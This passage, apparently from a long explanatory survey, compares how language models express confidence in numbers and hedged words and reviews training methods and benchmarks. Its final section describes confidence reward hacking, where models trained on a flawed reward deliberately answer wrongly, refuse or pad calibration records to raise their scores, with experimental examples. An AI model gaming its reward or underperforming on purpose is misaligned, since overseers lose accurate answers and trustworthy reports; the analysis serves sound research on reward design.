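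For example, the original chatbot stated that a garron (a small horse) is a type of lizard. The new system produced "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, largely because the system almost never sounded confident anymore. Of 3,793 test answers, the number that people judged to be confident fell from 1,062 to 72. Confident errors fell from about 917 to 44, but confident right answers also fell, from about 145 to 28. Heavy hedging makes sense for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, but the experiment doesn't show how the method would work on a model that is usually right.

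A predictor that used only the question did almost as well as the full calibrator. Much of what the calibrator learned may therefore have been about which kinds of questions BlenderBot tended to get wrong, rather than about particular answers.

A more recent method also rewrites finished answers, but it prompts a model instead of fine-tuning one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the rewriting model a set of target hedges, each with a range of confidence levels that a reader might infer from it. The prompt includes an instruction to match the confidence those hedges convey without changing the answer's meaning. The ranges come from a group of language models, not from human readers.

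Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, put hedges into the fine-tuning data, so that one model learned to write both the answer and the hedge. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0:

1. The model answers each training question four times.
2. The true-or-false query described earlier gives each answer a confidence score.
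3. A correction fitted on up to 2,000 other questions adjusts the scores to match the model's accuracy, without changing their order.
4. A table converts each score into a phrase. A score from 0.63 to 0.74 becomes "probably" or "I believe", for example, and one from 0.18 to 0.39 becomes "unlikely" or "I doubt". The table draws on a survey of the probabilities people associate with such phrases.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the answers with these phrases added.

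For TriviaQA, this produced between 7,600 and 12,600 training examples, depending on the model. The researchers tried putting the phrase before, within and after the answer, and calibration was best when it came after. They suggest this is because a model writes from left to right, so an earlier hedge can affect which answer it gives.

They report that the phrases matched the models' accuracy well on new questions from the same datasets. But they converted the phrases back into probabilities using the same table that had produced them, so the result shows that the models learned to use the table correctly. The survey gives some reason to think readers would agree with the table, but they didn't test this with readers.

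The method also relies on the model's judgment of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the scores were too poorly calibrated to use even after correction, so the researchers left that dataset out of the fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues' probe was also weak on misconceptions.

### Training on how a reader reacts

A developer can avoid a fixed table of phrases by training on a reader's reaction instead. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, did this with a second model in the role of the listener:

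1. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with a prompt that asks it to express its confidence.
2. Software removes the answer from each response, so that the listener has to judge by the wording.
3. The listener, another copy of Mistral-7B, gives a probability that it would accept the answer. A probability above 0.66, the median, counts as acceptance.
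4. The researchers compare responses to the same question. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects are equally good. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong answer that it accepts is worst of all.
5. They train the speaker on about 14,000 of these comparisons with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

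For Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The researchers then tested the trained model on people. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, and the analysis left out questions they could already answer. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the original, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (30 compared with 31). The test was small, and 17 of the 47 answers people accepted from the trained model were still wrong.

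Some of the benefit may have come from declining to answer. In the automated test, the trained Mistral model gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, although none of the training examples were refusals. After the same training, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 declined only 5% of questions.

The listener also responds to tone and detail, so the model learned to sound more authoritative when it was right. For example, it correctly named December as the month of the Pearl Harbor attack, gave its confidence as 100%, and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that people may find such answers annoying.

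A long answer makes many claims, so accepting or rejecting it as a whole gives only a rough signal. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead define a model as calibrated for a given reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first stage, they sampled several paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. For instance, if 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that name. They then fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs.

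The second stage is reinforcement learning. Llama writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer, so a probability of 0.6 yields −0.51 and a probability of 0.05 yields −3.0. Rewarding Doubt applies the same scoring rule to the confidence number a model states, but here the model can improve its score only by changing the probabilities the reader assigns.

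The simulated reader scores each possible answer separately, so its probabilities might not add up to 1. The reward therefore includes a penalty for totals above or below 1.

The researchers tested the result with human readers on TriviaQA, telling them to ignore anything they already knew about the answer.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy of forecasts | ECE of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
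| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The comparison with the correctness-only model overstates the method's benefit. That model's ECE of 0.404 equals its error rate of 40.4%, as happens when readers treat every answer as certain. Any sensible expression of doubt would improve on that. The second stage itself produces a smaller drop in ECE, from 0.163 to 0.116, and slightly better accuracy.

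Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. With a simulated reader, the fully trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 on TriviaQA, 0.21 on science exam questions and 0.34 on biomedical questions. When Llama wrote biographies, the ECE of individual claims was 0.27, compared with 0.60 for the correctness-only model.

The trained model often expressed its confidence as a percentage. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it wrote "I estimate with 75% confidence" before one claim and "I am uncertain whether" before another. Band and colleagues note that percentages leave little room for misreading. So the low error is partly evidence for putting numbers in prose, and we can't tell how well the model would have done with words alone.

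### Matching the model's own confidence

These methods all aim for wording that reflects how likely an answer is to be right. Yona and colleagues proposed a different goal, faithfulness, and introduced the faithfulness score described earlier. They define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. They use Gemini Ultra to estimate decisiveness from the wording, and they estimate internal confidence from 20 more samples, much as MetaFaith later did.

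A simple average of faithfulness scores could be misleading, because a model with high confidence in nearly every answer would score well without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence and give each bin equal weight. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's confidence in it. The average of these scores, taken evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1, is 0.5.

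With a standard prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised some models' scores, and the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the datasets. But the hedges were often misplaced, with models hedging some answers that they gave consistently and firmly stating others that changed from sample to sample. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites this study for the view that models' hedges are frequently miscalibrated.

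The exact scores depend on how accurately the judge rates hedges. Yona and colleagues found that its ratings generally agreed with those of human readers in a survey. But when MetaFaith tested the same scoring method on 300 hedged answers, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for MetaFaith's own prompt and judge. This casts doubt on small differences between models, but not on the finding that models didn't hedge at all by default.

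MetaFaith is a method for improving faithfulness through prompting alone. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found that most of them hedged unfaithfully. Asking the models to hedge helped only a little. In MetaFaith, one model writes instructions based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and a developer adds them to the target model's system prompt. The largest gain in faithfulness was 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers over baseline answers 83% of the time.

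They also found that methods for improving factual calibration mostly failed to improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. The two goals can conflict, as in the earlier example of a misconception that a model repeats every time. Liu and colleagues later tried to improve faithfulness with the two-stage reinforcement-learning method described above.

Another option is to change the hidden states while the model is writing. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, collected the questions that a model answered with the most and the least hedging. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding a multiple of it to the hidden states makes the answer more hedged, and subtracting it makes the answer firmer.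 A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

The direction controls how unsure the model sounds, which may have little to do with how unsure it is. To measure the model's actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this spread and the amount of hedging was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. They then used the direction to bring the hedging closer to the measured uncertainty.

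The table shows averages over three sets of questions. Each cell gives the percentage of answers before and after steering.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 48.5 → 46.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4 → 22.3 | 46.9 → 29.1 |
| Wrong but hedged | 0 → 3.4 | 0 → 6.3 |
| No answer | 19.1 → 27.9 | 7.8 → 21.2 |

Confident errors fell by about a third in both models, but only around a third of that reduction came from hedging wrong answers. The rest came from a drop in wrong answers overall. Meanwhile, refusals rose sharply, from 15% to 44% for Mistral on PopQA. A user who wants a best guess with a warning would often get a refusal instead.

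### Trained hedges against a prompted number

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge well without being told to, using 200 questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled ten answers and assigned the model one of five uncertainty levels based on how much the answers differed in meaning. They then paired the question with 40 sentences that other models, including GPT-5, had written to express that level, which gave 8,000 training examples.

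To score the hedges, the researchers trained a small model to convert wording into a confidence from 0 to 100. Its scores typically differed from average human ratings by about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using Yona and colleagues' decisiveness prompt. The researchers had first discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings they collected, keeping only those close to the average for each level of confidence, so the 7-point error understates how far a given reader might differ from the score.

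The table compares four ways of getting confidence from Qwen3-8B. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, and it wasn't part of the training data.

| Method | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number, prompted | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Hedges, default | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Hedges, prompted | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
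| Hedges, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

On NQ-Open, the fine-tuned hedges were far better than the prompted number on both measures. But the researchers had trained the model to hedge and not to report a number, so the two methods differed in both training and format. Prompted hedges and prompted numbers had the same AUROC, which suggests that the training, not the use of words, improved discrimination. The prompted hedges did have a lower ECE than the prompted numbers, at 0.41 compared with 0.66.

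On SimpleQA, the fine-tuned hedges had a slightly lower ECE than the prompted number but a worse AUROC. Telling the original model to hedge did better than fine-tuning on both measures. This is surprising because the 200 training questions came from SimpleQA, although the test excluded them.

The training may also have changed the model's answers. Apart from refusals, the example sentences all contained the right answer, whether or not Qwen could already answer correctly. Any change in accuracy would affect ECE. A fairer test would train separate copies of the model for words and numbers, as Lin and colleagues did, using the same questions and answers for both.

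## Which is better calibrated, the number or the words?

Several studies have compared stated numbers with confidence expressed in words, and each format was better calibrated in some of them. Almost all of these studies used models with no special training in reporting confidence, so they compare prompted numbers with prompted words.

### Hedges rated by another model

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), several of whom later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge, ran the largest comparison. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, they tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, law and history. In one prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge if it was unsure. They then removed the number from each response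 and had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how confident the rest sounded. They also calculated the token probability of each response.

On average across all 80 models, the hedges beat the next best method by about 10% on both ECE and AUROC. But the lead was largest in weak models and disappeared in several of the strongest.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, hedges | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedges |
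| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Surprisingly, the hedges of a 0.6-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of DeepSeek-R1. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The judge tended to give these responses low confidence scores, and many of them were wrong. So for small models, the score partly measures whether the response followed the instructions. A low score may still be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model hedges when its answer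 is more likely to be wrong.

The judge's ratings of the other models are also open to doubt. The researchers checked it on simple sentences, such as someone believing it is "highly likely" that their boss owns a blue car, and it put the phrases in a sensible order. But they acknowledge that they don't know how reliable it is elsewhere. They took their scoring method from Yona and colleagues, and when MetaFaith tested that method, its ratings agreed only weakly with people's. The required format also allowed only a letter in the answer, so any hedges had to go in the explanation.

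### Hedges rated by people

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* bases its scores on human readers instead. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, with different degrees of confidence. For each language, they recruited ten native speakers to read 80 of these answers and give the lowest and highest chance of being right that the wording seemed to convey. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, each answer had seven to ten ratings.

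A typical English rating spanned 23 percentage points, such as 40% to 63%. For about 11% of the phrases, including "I guess d", the readers' ranges didn't form one continuous block. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Each language had its own set of phrases, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

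The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the ratings of each phrase. To score a new hedge, they combined the distributions of the most similar phrases in their collection. The predicted average confidence was typically off by 0.075 on phrases held back for testing.

They then tested 23 versions of open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The probability that a model assigned to the letter of its answer was the best calibrated signal. How often the model gave the same answer in ten attempts was second, hedges were third, and stated percentages were the worst.

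When the researchers removed the answer options and five mid-sized models answered in their own words, hedges became better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.490 against 0.537. The AUROCs were 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probabilities, so neither was much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test stated numbers in this setting.

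An ECE of 0.49 is very poor. The models got only 25% of these questions right, so if they were overconfident throughout, their wording implied an average confidence of about 74%. Their Brier score was 0.405. A reader who ignored the hedges and assumed a 25% chance of a correct answer every time would have scored better, at 0.19.

### Words with fixed values

In a comparison of 24 methods that need only a model's text, Wang and Zhang instead gave each phrase a fixed value. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets: general trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and conversational questions about a passage. On average, the phrases did slightly worse than a single stated number, with an ECE of 0.254 versus 0.235 and an AUROC of 0.698 versus 0.722.

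This seems to contradict Tao and colleagues, but the averages hide a similar pattern. The table shows each model's results, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | ECE, number | ECE, phrase | AUROC, number | AUROC, phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

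The phrases were slightly better calibrated for the two smaller models, and the numbers were clearly better for the two stronger ones. In Tao and colleagues' table, the advantage of words also disappears as models improve. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the values assigned to the phrases may have suited the less accurate models better. If the trend is real, it would help explain why hedges also beat numbers in the multilingual study, which tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

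The way Wang and Zhang asked for the number affected calibration more than the choice between a number and a phrase. One prompt had the model list several possible answers, plus "none of the above", and give them probabilities that added up to 1. This cut the average ECE from 0.235 to 0.141. ECE fell most for Qwen3-4B on the questions that combine facts, from 0.64 to 0.20, although accuracy hardly changed. Wang and Zhang think this prompt works because it makes the model compare alternatives instead of judging one answer alone.

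Averaging over five responses helped both formats. It lowered the phrases' ECE to 0.146 and raised their AUROC to 0.790, which is better than a single number, but the model has to answer every question five times.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open-weight models on sorting text into categories, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 types of request. The models wrote a label and a confidence in JSON, without reasoning first. The confidence was either a percentage or one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" (counted as 20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). The table gives averages for nine of the models, excluding two small Llama models.

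| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage in JSON | 0.212 | 0.658 | 0.231 |
| Five-point scale in JSON | 0.150 | 0.636 | 0.202 |
| Token probability of the whole label | 0.223 | 0.764 | 0.232 |
| Token probability, averaged over the tokens that distinguish the labels | 0.185 | 0.754 | 0.211 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the label is right | 0.227 | 0.741 | 0.235 |

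The five-point scale had the lowest ECE of all the methods tested, although its lead over some of the token-probability methods wasn't statistically significant. It was much worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.636 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for most of the token-probability methods.

The values assigned to the phrases may account for much of the scale's good calibration. "Very confident" counted as 80%, and the models were right 72% of the time. A model that chose this phrase for every label would be overconfident by 8 percentage points, while one that always wrote 95% would be overconfident by 23. Neither would indicate which labels to check. Assigning every label a confidence of 0.72 would have given a Brier score of 0.20, about the same as the five-point scale's.

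Token probabilities are the better starting point for a developer who has some examples with known answers. The developer can use those examples to fit a correction that improves the probabilities' calibration without changing their order. Cook and Song expect this to work well, though they didn't try it. A similar correction to the verbal ratings couldn't separate two answers both marked "Very confident".

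### Why the results conflict

These studies differ in what they count as confidence in words. Tao and colleagues scored the wording of an explanation. In the multilingual study, the model wrote a hedge on a separate line marked "Confidence", and in Cook and Song's study, it chose a phrase for a JSON key. The last two are confidence fields filled with words, so good results for them are not good evidence that models hedge well in ordinary prose.

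The studies also measure token probability differently, which explains why it came first in the multilingual study but not in Tao and colleagues' averages. The multilingual study used the probability of the single letter the model gave as its choice between the options. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token in the response, so their figure also reflects how predictable the wording of the explanation was.

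Kim and Kang show that the text placed before an answer can change whether its token probability or the model's stated confidence is the better signal. They kept the models' original answers and stated confidence, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. With just the question before the answer, the token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for the stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, the token probability's AUROC rose to 0.757. Across 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, the better signal clearly switched in eight on AUROC, and it also switched in eight on ECE.

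Most of the change came from the instructions. When the prompt included an added instruction to give only a short guess, the stated number no longer had the higher AUROC, even though this prompt didn't mention confidence. In the multilingual study, the ECE of the letter probabilities was 0.11 with a plain prompt, but 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge.

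The source of the answer also matters. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer for the model to rate, the right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Rewriting a right answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. Developers who use a model to check answers from another source can't assume that its scores mean the same thing as scores for its own answers.

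Another reason is that ECE depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked GPT-4o the SimpleQA questions twice, first without answer options and then with one right option and three wrong ones.

| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No options | 35% | 0.450 |
| Four options | 73% | 0.037 |

These figures imply that the model's average stated confidence was roughly 0.8 without options and between 0.70 and 0.77 with them. The model appears to have gone from badly calibrated to almost perfectly calibrated mainly because its accuracy doubled, bringing it close to a stated confidence that had changed little.

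On the much easier TriviaQA questions, adding options raised GPT-4o's ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the model's confidence, but it must also have been underconfident on some questions. It got 95.6% of the TriviaQA questions right, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.044.

An ECE from one dataset therefore can't be compared directly with an ECE from another. AUROC avoids this problem, but it also varies with the subject. Tao and colleagues found that hedges had an AUROC more than 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in subjects that depend more on recall, such as law and history. Across their 80 models, how well calibrated the hedges were was almost unrelated to how well they ranked the answers.

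### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers disagree about whether it helps or harms calibration. Tao and colleagues write that it improved all three of their signals, but earlier work found that it harmed token probabilities.

Their own results support both views. They tested six Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and the table shows the averages.

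| Signal | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Hedges | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Token probability | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

Stated numbers improved on both measures in all six models, while the hedges hardly changed. Token probabilities became better at ranking answers in five of the models, but their calibration got worse in all six. Results were broadly similar across the five model families in the multilingual study. Post-training generally made token probabilities and repeated sampling better at ranking answers but less well calibrated, while it improved the calibration of both numbers and hedges. The researchers attributed the improvement to better instruction-following, since a model has to follow the prompt to report its confidence.

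Someone who can read only the model's text is generally better off with the post-trained version, while someone who uses token probabilities may need to correct them. Both studies explicitly prompted models to hedge, so they don't contradict the evidence that training on human preferences makes models hedge less when nobody asks them to.

It is harder to tell which part of post-training is responsible. Chhikara found that a Qwen model, which he classes as trained without human feedback, was better calibrated than two Llama models trained with it. But the Qwen model had 32 billion parameters and the Llama models had 8 billion each, so the difference could be due to size.

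Training a model to reason before answering also lowers ECE, but much of the improvement can come from better answers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 59% to 84%, and the ECE of its stated number fell from 0.32 to 0.07. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 0.91. Its AUROC also rose from 0.71 to 0.76, so its scores became somewhat more informative.

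### Calibration of the leading models

Almost all the calibration figures for leading models in 2026 are for confidence stated as a number. One source is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, for which models report a confidence with each answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checks the exam's questions and answers and revises the faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the leading models, got 40% of the questions right on the original exam, with a calibration error of 0.56, and 48% right on the revised exam, with a calibration error of 0.49.

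In both cases, the accuracy and the error add up to about 0.97, as they would if the model had stated a confidence of around 97% for nearly every question. Mistakes in an answer key can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. On the revised questions alone, correcting the key reduced the calibration error from 0.74 to 0.45.

Newer models are still often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions that they answer as agents. In one test, the models gave 167 wrong answers, with a stated confidence above 80 for 72% of them and below 50 for only 9%. The models were badly calibrated, since they routinely stated 90 to 100 and were right much less often than that. Their confidence in wrong answers would not prove this by itself, because a model that states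 90 every time and is right 90% of the time is also confident in all of its mistakes.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 private questions, has more encouraging results. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser, despite reasonable accuracy. On a question with four options, someone who guesses and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.19, and a model can easily do worse by being very confident in its wrong answers.

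Poorly calibrated numbers can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. It substantially overestimated how well it would do, but its estimates were somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures. A mathematician could use them to decide which conjectures to give the model first, but not to predict how many it will resolve.

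### Trained numbers against trained words

None of these comparisons shows which format would do better after equally good training. Of the training experiments described earlier, only Lin and colleagues' work with GPT-3 on arithmetic used the same labels to train both formats.

Results from separate training studies can't fill this gap. On TriviaQA, for example, Xi and colleagues' trained numbers had a much lower ECE than Band and colleagues' trained text, but they came from a much newer model with twice as many parameters. Band and colleagues' figure also includes errors by the people who read the text.

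Besides matching the training, a fair test would need people to read the hedges and estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Using a conversion table or a judge model instead could make the words look better or worse calibrated than they are to a reader.

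## Can a model game its reported confidence?

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Confidence becomes a target when a developer picks the model with the lowest calibration error, trains a model on a confidence reward, or gives work to a model because it reports a high score. Each of these can favour less informative reports. Training makes better-rewarded outputs more likely whether or not the developer meant to reward them, so a model can game its reported confidence without intending to deceive.

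### A perfect calibration score from a useless report

In the opening example, stating 0.6 for every answer brought the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0, lower than an overconfident model's, although the score was useless for deciding which answers to check. A constant score can also get a lower ECE than honest scores. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of five questions and a 30% chance on each of five others. If it reports 0.9 and 0.3, its expected ECE is about 0.15 from luck alone, because the share right in a bin of five answers is rarely close to the true chance. If it reports 0.6 every time, all ten answers share one bin, some of the luck cancels out, and the expected ECE is only 0.09.

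Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing every reported confidence with the average of all the reports never raises expected calibration error (ECE), whatever the outcomes. The same was true of every other calibration measure they knew of. In their most extreme example, the true chances of being right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so an honest model reports a different number for each answer. If each number has its own bin, each bin holds one answer and is either 0% or 100% right, so ECE is at least 1/3 however long the test is. A model that always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a long test.

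They also designed a measure that gives honest reports the lowest expected error, so a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. The measure splits the reports into two bins, adds up the differences between report and outcome in each bin, and squares the two totals. The final score is the average over all possible splitting points.

Even this measure can't show that a constant confidence report is useless. A model that always reports its true average accuracy is calibrated, so any sound measure of calibration alone has to give it an error near zero on a long enough test. Evaluators therefore need to report AUROC or the Brier score as well.

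Honest reporting is harder to incentivize when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A forecaster that has said 0.6 ten times and been right only five times can improve its calibration record by saying 0.6 about something it knows is certain. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no sound and complete calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal in this setting. An agent that sees its results as it works could use this trick, but a model answering separate test questions can't.

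### Getting answers wrong on purpose

The Brier score is a good defence against gaming when the answers are fixed, but a model in training also chooses its answers. It can deliberately answer wrongly, or decline to answer, and state a low confidence because it is rewarded for correctly predicting its own failure. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

RLCR's reward, which subtracts the squared error of the confidence from correctness, gives no incentive to do this. A small change to the reward creates one. Let the squared error have a weight of k, so that a right answer at confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states p, its expected reward is

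p − k[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − kp(1 − p).

This is p² with a weight of 1 and p(2p − 1) with a weight of 2. The second expression is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a deliberate error at zero confidence scores 0 under either weight.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, weight 1 | Honest attempt, weight 2 | Honest attempt, no correctness reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
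| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

With a weight of 2 and a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so the model does better by giving up. If the reward is the Brier score alone (last column), giving up beats every attempt that isn't certain to be right or wrong.

Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that can't be gamed this way:

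1. Higher confidence earns more on a right answer and less on a wrong one.
2. For any chance of being right, stating that chance gives the best expected reward, which is what makes it a proper scoring rule.
3. When the model states its confidence honestly, a better chance of being right earns a higher expected reward.

The third condition matters because a model can always lower its own accuracy. If it has a 40% chance of being right, it could give its best answer three times out of four, write gibberish the rest of the time and always state a confidence of 0.3. It would then be right 30% of the time and perfectly calibrated. The reward must be designed so that this strategy never earns more than always giving the best answer and stating 0.4.

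Once the other two conditions hold, the third requires only that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence of zero. With a weight of k, the right answer earns 1 − k there and the wrong one earns 0, so the largest safe value of k is 1, the weight RLCR uses. Checking at zero is enough because, as confidence increases, the expected reward for honesty rises at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. Under the first condition, this difference only grows with confidence, so if it isn't negative at zero, it never will be.

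To test whether models would exploit a bad reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source passages randomly removed from each question. Questions that lost relevant passages became harder. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
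| Squared error, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. The logarithmic reward did more damage because it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of a right answer is below about 65%.

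In the final training step under the weight of 2, for example, the model gave the same company name in all eight of its responses to one question, at a confidence of 60 or 70. On another, it gave an answer twice and declined six times, with responses such as "Unknown" at a confidence of 0. On a third, it declined all eight times.

The incentive didn't always produce the behaviour. On the mathematics dataset BigMath, the same model with the same weight of 2 got 31.9% of hard problems right, compared with 32.3% under the correctness reward. But on DeepMath, another mathematics dataset, its accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy problems. Qwen3-4B gave up on many of the HotpotQA questions but not on DeepMath, where it got about 70% right, so an attempt was usually rewarded. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs. Their models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the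 experiments don't show how readily a large model would learn to exploit the same loophole.

A developer might not notice the problem from confidence scores alone. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, had an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.12 after training with a weight of 2 on the modified HotpotQA. With a weight of 1, it had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.21. The first model looks better on both measures, but it got only 30% of the questions right, compared with 42% for the second. It had replaced many difficult attempts with refusals that were easy to score. Accuracy minus the Brier score correctly ranks the second model higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.17.

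Some of these refusals might be welcome. If the relevant passage is missing, a person may find "not enough information" more useful than a guess, even though the researchers counted it as wrong. A developer who wants a model to decline when its chance of being right is below 50% could choose the weight of 2 deliberately. The danger is choosing it by accident, because gibberish earns the same reward as an honest refusal.

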